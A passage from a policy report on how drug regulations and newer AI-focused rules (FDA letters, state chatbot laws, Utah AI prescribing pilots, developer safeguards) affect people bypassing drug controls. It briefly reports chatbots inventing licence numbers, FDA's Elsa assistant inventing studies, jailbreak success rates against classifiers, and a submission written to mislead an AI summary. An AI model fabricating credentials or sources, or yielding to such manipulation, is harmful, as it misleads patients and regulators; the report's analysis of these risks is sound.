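This is displacement, the movement of users to another product when one becomes harder to get. An evaluation that counted only OxyContin misuse would have made the policy look successful. The two studies mainly capture people who were already dependent. The new tablet may also have kept others from starting, but that benefit would take longer to appear in death statistics. Most people who buy weight-loss drugs online are not dependent on them and might stop if the drugs became harder to get. Some would switch, though, probably from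 compounded drugs to vials that no pharmacy has handled.

### Banning everything psychoactive

By 2016 British shops were openly selling synthetic drugs that imitated cannabis or stimulants. Each time the government banned one, chemists altered the molecule slightly and sold the result as a "legal high". The Psychoactive Substances Act, in force from May 2016, ended this by banning the supply of any substance meant to be taken for its psychoactive effect, with exemptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines.

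A 2018 Home Office review of the law found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the products. In the national crime survey for England and Wales, the share of adults under 60 who had used such a substance in the past year fell from 0.7% to 0.4%, and the share among people aged 16 to 24 fell from 2.6% to 1.2%. But use had already been falling, and the review had no comparison group because the law applied to the whole country. Some of the supply moved to street dealers. Homeless people and prisoners, who were among the heaviest users, kept using synthetic cannabis.

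A short follow-up can mislead by making a temporary fall in deaths look like success. In England and Wales, deaths involving these substances fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018.

The ban achieved its most direct aim, which was to remove the legal advantage of selling an unlisted molecule. An AI system that could propose thousands of such molecules would therefore not help a seller avoid the ban. Sellers could still try to claim an exemption. In 2017 two prosecutions for selling nitrous oxide collapsed after defendants argued that it was a medicine, but the Court of Appeal rejected that argument the next year. Otherwise, the law's effect depends on the expected penalty, and a high-street shop is much easier to catch than a dealer with a phone.

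### Two American statutes

The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 is named after a Californian teenager who died in 2001 after buying an opioid painkiller online. It bars doctors from prescribing controlled drugs over the internet unless they have examined the patient in person at least once, with some exceptions for telemedicine.

It is hard to tell what the Act achieved. Researchers at Columbia University counted 581 websites advertising or selling controlled drugs in 2007 and 365 in 2008. They published the 2008 figure in July, before Congress passed the Act in late September. Card companies and prosecutors were already putting pressure on the sites, so anyone who simply compared 2007 with 2009 would have credited the Act with a decline that began before it passed.

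The Act also left out most prescription drugs because it covered only controlled ones. Tramadol was not federally controlled until 2014, so Cicero and Ellis could still find people buying it through online questionnaires after the Act took effect. Semaglutide and tirzepatide are not controlled drugs, so Medvi's customers did not need to meet a doctor.

In March 2020 the government waived the in-person visit for controlled drugs because of the pandemic, and it has extended the waiver several times. The telehealth company Done grew quickly under the waiver by prescribing stimulants for attention deficit disorder. Prosecutors said it arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million pills, and a jury convicted its founder in November 2025. The waiver also did some good. Among Medicare patients with opioid addiction, those treated by telehealth were more likely to stay in treatment and less likely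 to need medical care for an overdose. Patients were not randomly assigned to telehealth, but the finding is a reason to doubt that requiring the visit again for every controlled drug would be an improvement.

Congress passed the second statute, the Drug Quality and Security Act, in November 2013, a year after the meningitis outbreak traced to a compounding pharmacy. The act confirmed that ordinary compounding pharmacies need a prescription for each patient. It also created a category called the outsourcing facility, which may make drugs in bulk without individual prescriptions if it registers with the FDA, follows the manufacturing standards that apply to drug companies and reports serious side effects.

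About 80 companies have registered. The FDA also increased its inspections, conducting nearly 500 in the first four years, and oversaw more than 150 recalls. These figures don't measure safety. There has been no outbreak on the scale of 2012 since, but there was none in the decade before it either, and such outbreaks are too rare for anyone to measure a change in their rate. Smaller failures continued. In 2017, dozens of patients in Texas suffered damage to their sight after compounded eye injections.

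Registration is voluntary, so a dishonest pharmacy can avoid the law by claiming to be a small one. The New England Compounding Center passed itself off as a small pharmacy by inventing patients.

### Legal routes to unapproved drugs

A government can also try to reduce bypass by offering a lawful alternative. Under expanded access, the FDA authorises more than a thousand requests a year to treat patients with experimental drugs. Nobody seems to have measured how many of those patients would otherwise have gone to a foreign clinic or bought from a grey-market seller.

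The Right to Try Act of 2018 was supposed to open a faster route to unapproved drugs. Companies must report its use to the FDA each year, and their reports have covered only a handful of drugs. The obstacle was mostly supply, since the law does not require companies to provide drugs or insurers to pay for them. Thousands of patients had enrolled to receive ddI earlier, during the AIDS epidemic, when its manufacturer was willing to supply it.

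A chatbot can fill in an expanded access form and write a persuasive letter to a manufacturer. This could help a patient whose doctor has no time, but it doesn't increase the supply of an experimental drug.

### The peptide decisions of 2026

Peptides are the largest current test of a legal route. In late 2023 the FDA put 19 of them on a list of substances that pharmacies should not compound, citing safety concerns such as immune reactions. Your Local Epidemiologist's *Peptides, explained* describes a grey market that replaced the pharmacies, with overseas suppliers selling the same substances under a research label. Some of this was surely displacement, but podcasters and influencers were creating new demand during the same period, and without a comparison group nobody can say how much of the grey market would have appeared anyway.

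On February 27, 2026, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced on Joe Rogan's podcast that about 14 of the 19 would become available from pharmacies again. Clinics began advertising within hours, although no rule had changed.

The FDA's scientists disagreed with the plan. *FDA scientists flag concerns with peptides, the trendy molecules RFK Jr. supports* (Stone, 2026) reported in June that their review documents noted a lack of good evidence that the peptides were safe or worked. In July, the staff recommended against all seven peptides that an advisory panel considered, but the panel backed six, in nonbinding votes that AP (2026) called narrow. *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) called it highly unusual for a committee to vote against the staff's advice.

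The policy came on October 28 from Kennedy's office instead of the FDA. HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) states that the department does not intend to act against licensed pharmacies or doctors who compound BPC-157, epitalon, KPV, MOTS-c, semax or TB-500 while the FDA works on a permanent list. *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy* (Steinzor, 2026) lists some of its conditions, including a prescription for each patient, traceable ingredients, quality testing and safety reporting. The department can reconsider if a safety problem appears. It gave no end date, as NCPA's *FDA grants enforcement discretion to compounding six peptides* (2026) points out to pharmacists.

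The peptides remain unapproved, and compounding them remains technically illegal. The government has only said that it won't enforce the rule.

#### Whether buyers will switch

Supporters argue that people are injecting these peptides anyway and would be safer with a product from a pharmacy. In NPR's *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* (2026), Scott Brunner, who heads a trade group for compounding pharmacies, said the policy offers a "more accountable alternative". Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that all peptides should go through the normal approval process and that Kennedy had undermined the FDA.

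Brunner's argument is strongest on contamination and wrong doses, which testing can catch. It would take clinical trials to show whether BPC-157 heals tendons or has some slow side effect, and nobody has run them. The argument also depends on buyers switching to pharmacies, and many probably won't. The policy covers only small pharmacies, not outsourcing facilities. The head of one Florida company told NPR that it would probably make just one of the six peptides and would not meet demand. Pharmacy products will probably also cost more than grey-market vials because of the prescription and the tests. When pharmacies could lawfully copy GLP-1 drugs during the shortages, people still bought grey-market versions.

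Some of the pharmacies' customers may not be new. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *PSM files Citizen Petition with FDA to stop unsafe compounding* (2026) reports that four pharmacies in Texas and Pennsylvania compounded several of these peptides and mailed them to the group's buyers in the weeks before the policy. The group campaigns against the loosening, and it chose which pharmacies to approach. But its purchases show that at least part of the trade was already going through licensed pharmacies that were breaking the rule.

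The policy could also increase total use, even if the grey market shrinks, because people who would never buy a vial from an unknown website may accept the same substance from a pharmacy. The telehealth company Hims & Hers met White House reviewers about the policy five days before its release, according to Steinzor. If large telehealth companies start to sell peptides, patients may be able to meet the prescription requirement by filling in the kind of online questionnaire that nearly always got Chetty's simulated patient a weight-loss drug.

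Five weeks after the announcement, there are no results. The policy could still provide a reasonably good natural experiment if researchers started collecting data now. The panel rejected one peptide, emideltide, which could serve as a comparison for the other six, though it is probably less popular. Some states may also refuse to relax their own pharmacy rules, and their residents would make another comparison group. Researchers could track grey-market sales, the quality of the vials, calls to poison centres and, because people could move in either direction between the legal and grey markets, the total number of people using peptides. The FDA's advisers expect to consider five more peptides in February, so the effects of this policy may soon be hard to separate from those of a second.

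### How good the evidence is, and what AI changes

The table ranks the policies by the strength of the evidence about their effects, not by how well they worked, and the policy with the strongest evidence backfired.

| Policy | Basis for the estimate | Main result | How long it lasted | Cost it raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxyContin reformulation, 2010 | States with more and less exposure, two research teams | Less misuse, more heroin deaths | Years | Materials |
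| Closure of two chemical suppliers, 1995 | Very large, abrupt change in several measures | Price tripled, hospital admissions halved | 4 to 18 months | Materials |
| Paracetamol pack limit, 1998 | Long time series, disputed comparison groups | 36% to 43% fewer deaths in England and Wales | At least 11 years | Time and effort |
| Action on card payments, 2011–12 | Repeated test purchases | Counterfeit software sales collapsed, pharmacies less affected | Unknown after mid-2012 | Intermediary |
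| Psychoactive Substances Act, 2016 | Before and after, no comparison group | Open sale ended, deaths fell and then returned | Shops closed for good, deaths down for one year | Expected penalty |
| Ryan Haight Act, 2008 | Website counts that fell before the law | Unclear | Unclear | Intermediary |
| Compounding law, 2013 | Counts of inspections and recalls | Unclear | Unclear | Expected penalty |
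| Expanded access and right to try | Counts of requests or drugs | Effect on bypass unmeasured | Unknown | None (a lawful alternative) |
| Peptide policy, 2026 | None yet | Unknown | Unknown | None (a lawful alternative) |

The top two policies both raised the cost of materials, which AI does little to reduce. Neither was a lasting success, because methamphetamine producers found new suppliers and OxyContin users switched to heroin. Raising a cost that AI can't lower only helps if people can't easily find another supplier or a substitute, and an AI system may be quite good at finding one for them.

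Controls on card payments are less exposed to AI, since a seller who changes banks has to pay again each time. The pack limit is also less exposed, because it applies to a physical product. The compounding law and the questionnaires now used in place of an examination are more exposed, because much of what they require can be met with a plausible document.

The Ryan Haight Act's in-person visit with a doctor is the requirement AI is least able to imitate. Its effect on bypass is also among the least well measured. If the government ends the waiver of this requirement for some drugs or places before others, researchers would finally have a comparison group.

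## Rules and safeguards aimed at AI-assisted bypass

Since 2025, American regulators, state legislatures and technology companies have introduced measures that apply more directly to AI, or to the online sellers who use it. Most are too new for a before-and-after study. The organisations behind them usually count their own actions, such as letters sent or accounts closed, and seldom measure whether bypass fell.

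### Letters to telehealth companies

In September 2025 the FDA began a campaign against misleading drug advertising. National Law Review's *FDA's Focus Returns to Compounding and Telehealth* (2026) counts roughly 80 warning letters and 40 milder "untitled" letters in the first wave, only some of them about compounded drugs. Lawyers at Holland & Knight (2025) said the September letters were the first they had seen that singled out telehealth providers. The FDA sent telehealth companies another 30 warning letters in the second wave and 25 in June 2026. It sent the second wave on February 20, 2026, but did not publish it until March 3, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*.

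A warning letter carries no fine, but the agency uses it to demand a correction and threaten further action, such as seizing the products. In the economic model of bypass, this raises the expected penalty, though only slightly if companies doubt that the agency will follow up.

The letters mostly concern what companies claim about compounded drugs, not whether they may sell them. The FDA has published a list of claims to avoid, such as calling a compounded drug "generic" or saying it comes from an FDA-approved pharmacy. A company can comply by rewriting its website, which a language model could do in minutes, and keep selling the same vials. Patients still benefit if the new wording makes clear that the drug is unapproved, and the burden on honest pharmacies is small.

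Nobody appears to have checked systematically whether the recipients changed their conduct, and individual cases differ. *FDA puts former Rancho Santa Fe pharmacist on notice* (Grabish, 2026) reported that a former pharmacist in California agreed to stop selling unapproved weight-loss injections online after a warning. Matthew Kawa ignored two letters and went to prison. Medvi denied that its letter was addressed to it. According to Epocrates, one pharmacy that supplied the clinics in the University of Colorado study had received several FDA warning letters since 2023.

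Wider figures don't show whether the letters worked either. In that study, 92% of the clinics were still offering compounded semaglutide (American Med Spa Association's *Study Finds Clinics Continue to Prescribe Compounded GLP-1s* (2026)), but the researchers were not testing the letters' effect. The FDA had received more than 1,700 reports of adverse events involving compounded semaglutide and tirzepatide by May 2026, up from about 1,150 the previous July. That total is cumulative, so it would have risen even if the letters had worked.

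A proper test of the campaign's effect would be fairly cheap because two baselines exist. Yale researchers recorded misleading claims on sellers' websites before the campaign began (Scully, 2025, *New Study Finds Online Advertising for Compounded Diabetes and Weight-Loss Drugs*). A federal survey from July and August 2025, *Use of Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Medications and Modified Medication Use Among Adults*, found that about one in ten American adults had taken a GLP-1 drug in the past year, and about one in five of those had taken a compounded version. Repeating both studies would show whether sellers had changed their claims and whether fewer people were taking compounded versions, although manufacturers' price cuts could also reduce use.

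Researchers would have to check each site just before its letter as well as after, because otherwise they could credit the letter with removing products that were already gone. In *An Observational Study of Regulatory Violations Related to Online Tobacco Product Marketing*, only 73% of the 227 products that the FDA named in letters to 89 retailers were on sale online when it issued the letters.

Even a successful warning may leave other sellers in business. *Online Availability of Diamond Shruumz Before and After FDA Recall Initiation* reports at least 47 active online sellers after the manufacturer recalled Diamond Shruumz, a brand of edibles linked to illnesses.

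The FDA might achieve more by acting against the businesses that many sellers share. AJMC (2026) reports that many of the brands that received letters employ their prescribers through the same affiliated medical groups. A seller can open a new website much more easily than it can find new doctors, so pressure on those groups would make intermediaries harder to find. That pressure would also affect patients whom the same doctors treat properly.

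The FDA has begun to target the supply of copied weight-loss drugs. In September 2026 it warned a major compounding pharmacy about making them in "inordinate amounts", according to CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?*. It has also proposed to stop outsourcing facilities from making semaglutide and tirzepatide in bulk except during shortages. Drug Topics (2026) notes that this would not directly affect pharmacies that fill individual prescriptions, which most telehealth companies now need. Drug manufacturers are also pursuing compounders, and Novo Nordisk has sued more than 100 of them, according to Healthcare Brew's *Some telehealth GLP-1 prescriptions have little clinician oversight, little regulation*.

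### Software outside FDA review

The FDA loosened its approach to health software while it was tightening its policing of advertisements. On January 6, 2026, it revised two guidance documents, one on clinical decision support (software that helps a clinician choose a diagnosis or treatment) and one on low-risk wellness products. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation" of AI, although neither document mentions AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual for the agency to make such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

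By law, decision software escapes classification as a medical device only if it advises a health professional and lets that person review the basis for its recommendation, so that the professional still makes the decision. The FDA previously held that software offering a single recommendation generally did not qualify. It now says it will not enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate. It also leaves alone some prediction software and some wearables that take measurements without piercing the skin, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*.

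Software that tells a patient which drug to take does not qualify for the exclusion, because its advice does not go through a professional. But its maker can try to present it as a wellness product. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises companies that want wellness status to keep their claims, design and marketing strictly about wellness and to avoid features that imply diagnosis. The FDA can still intervene if a product refers to diseases or is meant for urgent decisions.

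The guidance therefore makes bypass no harder or riskier. It lets more products lawfully skip review, which benefits makers of harmless products by sparing them the expense. But a chatbot's marketing may stay within the policy while its conversations do not, much as GPT-4 failed to follow its instructions in emergencies. Nobody appears to have measured how many products now skip review because of the change, or whether their users are better or worse off.

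### State laws on chatbots as clinicians

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence or that their advice comes from a licensed person. State licensing boards can pursue the developer or the company that deploys the system, and each prohibited use counts as a separate violation. The law directly addresses chatbots like those on Instagram that invented licence numbers. It raises the expected penalty for impersonation and costs an honest developer almost nothing. But a chatbot that never claims a licence can give the same advice. The law also may not cover Medvi's invented doctors, because they advertised drugs, not an AI system.

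In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that bars anyone from using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Nevada passed a similar law that year, while Utah regulates mental health chatbots through disclosure and privacy rules.

The makers of Ash, an app they call AI therapy, complied with the Illinois law by no longer offering it in the state, and they encouraged users there to contact their legislators. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people use for the same purpose, remained available. If Ash's former users switched to a general chatbot, the law moved them to a product with fewer features designed for people in distress.

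Lawful users also face a heavier burden in Illinois than in California, because the Illinois ban applies no matter how well a product performs. A chatbot with trial results as good as Therabot's could not treat patients there on its own.

California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 their operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The data will be useful, but it is another count of activity, and a rise in referrals could mean either that the chatbots had become better at spotting people in danger or that more users were in danger.

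### Utah's trial of AI prescribing

Utah has taken nearly the opposite approach by letting AI do part of a gatekeeper's job. In January 2026, it agreed to let a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions automatically, under a state programme that can suspend rules for AI companies. The state will not enforce its professional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)).

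A patient confirms their identity and answers the chatbot's questions about their health. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either renews it for up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes injectables, controlled drugs and new prescriptions. Doctors review every renewal in the first phase, and will check 10% of cases in the second and a random sample in the third.

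Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. In the rest, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors supported renewal in 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended it. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, who considered the referral overcautious about a third of the time.

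These results are encouraging but limited, because the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The 97% figure is also biased upward, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had hesitated, and might have objected to some that the first approved. Utah has started an independent evaluation. The state's presentation to the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement.

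The more serious gap for bypass is that the doctors judged each request using the information the AI had collected. If a patient lied about side effects or another illness, the doctor and the AI could agree and both be wrong. An outside team that attacked the system found potential weaknesses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says the safeguards make harm to "typical users" unlikely, but a person trying to deceive a prescriber is not a typical user. The pharmacy database is a better defence, since the patient can't edit it. In May the state considered requiring access to patients' medical records, and it later listed stronger record requirements among its improvements to the trial.

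Utah's medical board learned of the programme only after it had begun and asked the state to suspend it. The state refused, pointing out that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and later set up a joint working group with the board. The American College of Physicians objects that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. That is true, but a busy doctor may approve a refill without speaking to the patient, and a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine. No published results yet show whether Doctronic's patients take their drugs more reliably or stay healthier.

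The legal scholar Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted system without going through the original scrutiny again. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that she also found the contract unclear about who is responsible if an error injures a patient. Utah has since put Mello on an advisory group and says it has updated the terms to clarify liability.

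By October 2026 Utah's programme had grown to four such pilots (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). One of them, run by Nolla Health, lets AI issue initial prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face, and prices start at $4.99 a month. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. Two doctors must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, a doctor checks a monthly sample of 10%, along with any case involving a side effect.

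To move on, Nolla must show 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events. Even if none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or one patient in 170. For the first 100 patients alone, it could be as high as about 3%. Whether Nolla meets the agreement target depends on how it counts agreement. Doctronic would have missed the target with its 91% figure and met it with its 97% figure.

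Utah's trials could reduce bypass by making the lawful route cheap and quick, so that fewer people order refills from an illegal pharmacy, but they don't make bypass itself harder or riskier. They could also give dishonest patients an automated prescriber that they can try repeatedly. The state could measure both effects by asking users where they would otherwise have got the drug and by sending in test patients with false histories.

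### What AI developers have done

AI companies set usage rules, train models to refuse some requests, and watch accounts for misuse. In October 2025 OpenAI's rules barred the use of its services for tailored medical advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Some users thought this meant ChatGPT would stop answering health questions, but OpenAI said ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. Such a rule gives the company grounds to close the account of a business that sells AI consultations, but it does little to limit what an ordinary user can ask.

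Sonali Sharma and colleagues found that 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, but just under 1% did in 2025. Disclaimers may not change what anyone does, so their loss doesn't prove that harm rose, but companies could have kept this safeguard at almost no cost.

In mental health results published in October 2025, OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation. This measures the model's responses, but not what happens to users. Two months earlier, the company had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which is consistent with Sam Nelson's logs.

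The best published evidence on blocking misuse concerns weapons. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. With the classifiers in place, attempts to trick the model into helping with weapons succeeded 4.4% of the time, down from 86%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running costs rose by about 24%.

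A similar filter could probably catch requests for help making a banned drug, but it would be much less effective against requests for paperwork meant for dishonest use. Honest and dishonest researchers both ask for consent forms, study plans and tables of sample data, and there may be nothing in the text to tell their requests apart, as with SocioHack's innocently worded requests. A filter strict enough to stop dishonest researchers would also obstruct honest ones.

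Account monitoring is more likely to catch misuse, because a company can see a pattern across many requests, such as one customer writing testimonials for hundreds of invented patients. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned, mostly for fraud, hacking and influence campaigns. The reports show that the companies catch some offenders, but not what share they catch or whether the offenders return under another name.

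These measures make know-how slightly harder to get for people who use the leading commercial services. Anyone can avoid them by running an open-weight model, which its developer has published for download and can't monitor. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading commercial ones, and a drug seller can write a web page with a weaker model.

### Checks on advertisers

Online platforms can make it harder for sellers to find customers by restricting who can advertise. Since 2010, Google has accepted pharmacy advertisements aimed at Americans only from certified businesses. In 2011, it forfeited $500 million for earlier running advertisements from Canadian pharmacies that illegally shipped drugs to the United States. Meta requires online pharmacies and telehealth companies to be certified before they promote prescription drugs.

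Google's rule is one of the few measures here with evidence about how users responded. The economists Matthew Chesnes, Weijia Dai and Ginger Zhe Jin compared clicks on pharmacy websites before and after the change. The banned pharmacies lost traffic overall, but some users reached them through ordinary search results instead. Banned pharmacies with no certification lost more traffic than those certified by another organisation. The study measured clicks, so it can't show whether people received safer drugs. Some of the banned pharmacies were probably selling genuine medicine at lower prices, so the rule probably left some of their customers worse off.

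Certification works only if the platform also monitors certified advertisers and their affiliates. Medvi's invented doctors, for example, advertised on Meta. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta estimated that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including banned medical products. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Meta called the revenue estimate rough and too inclusive.

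A high threshold for banning advertisers protects honest ones from wrongful bans, but it makes evasion easier for a seller who can generate hundreds of different advertisements. Checks on the advertiser's legal identity and bank account would be harder to defeat than checks on the advertisement because identities and bank accounts are harder to replace, just as a card-payment account is harder to replace than a website. Sellers who recruit customers through podcasts, private groups or influencers can avoid both kinds of check.

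### Gatekeepers with AI of their own

When the FDA launched its enforcement campaign on drug advertising in September 2025, it said it was using AI to monitor advertisements for violations. This may help explain how it sent more letters in six months than in the previous decade, although a decision to send standard letters would also explain it. The agency has not published how many violations the software missed or how many advertisements it wrongly flagged.

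The FDA has a longer record with imports, where a system called PREDICT scores commercial shipments by risk, using details such as the product and the importer's history, so that inspectors know which to open. The agency later tested machine learning on records of past seafood shipments and reported that it could almost triple the chance of identifying a dangerous one. A similar gain with drugs would matter a good deal, because in the worked example of bypass, evasion collapsed once the regulator caught a little over three times as many people. But seafood importers file detailed declarations, whereas a grey-market seller posts small parcels and may lie about what is in them.

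The FDA's reviewers have had a general AI assistant, Elsa, since June 2025. The agency said it would help them summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and choose factories to inspect. In July, employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. One said that any output they didn't have time to check was unreliable. FDA commissioner Marty Makary replied that staff did not have to use it.

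Those complaints concern an early version, and models have improved much since. But reviewers use such a tool to save time, so they still have an incentive not to check its output. Elsa's errors could also hurt honest companies, for example if a reviewer questioned a sound application because Elsa's output cited a study that doesn't exist. A dishonest applicant might write a submission so that an AI summary would leave out the submission's weakest part.

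AI could help reviewers most by comparing documents that an applicant expects nobody to read together, such as the same patient's results in two trials.
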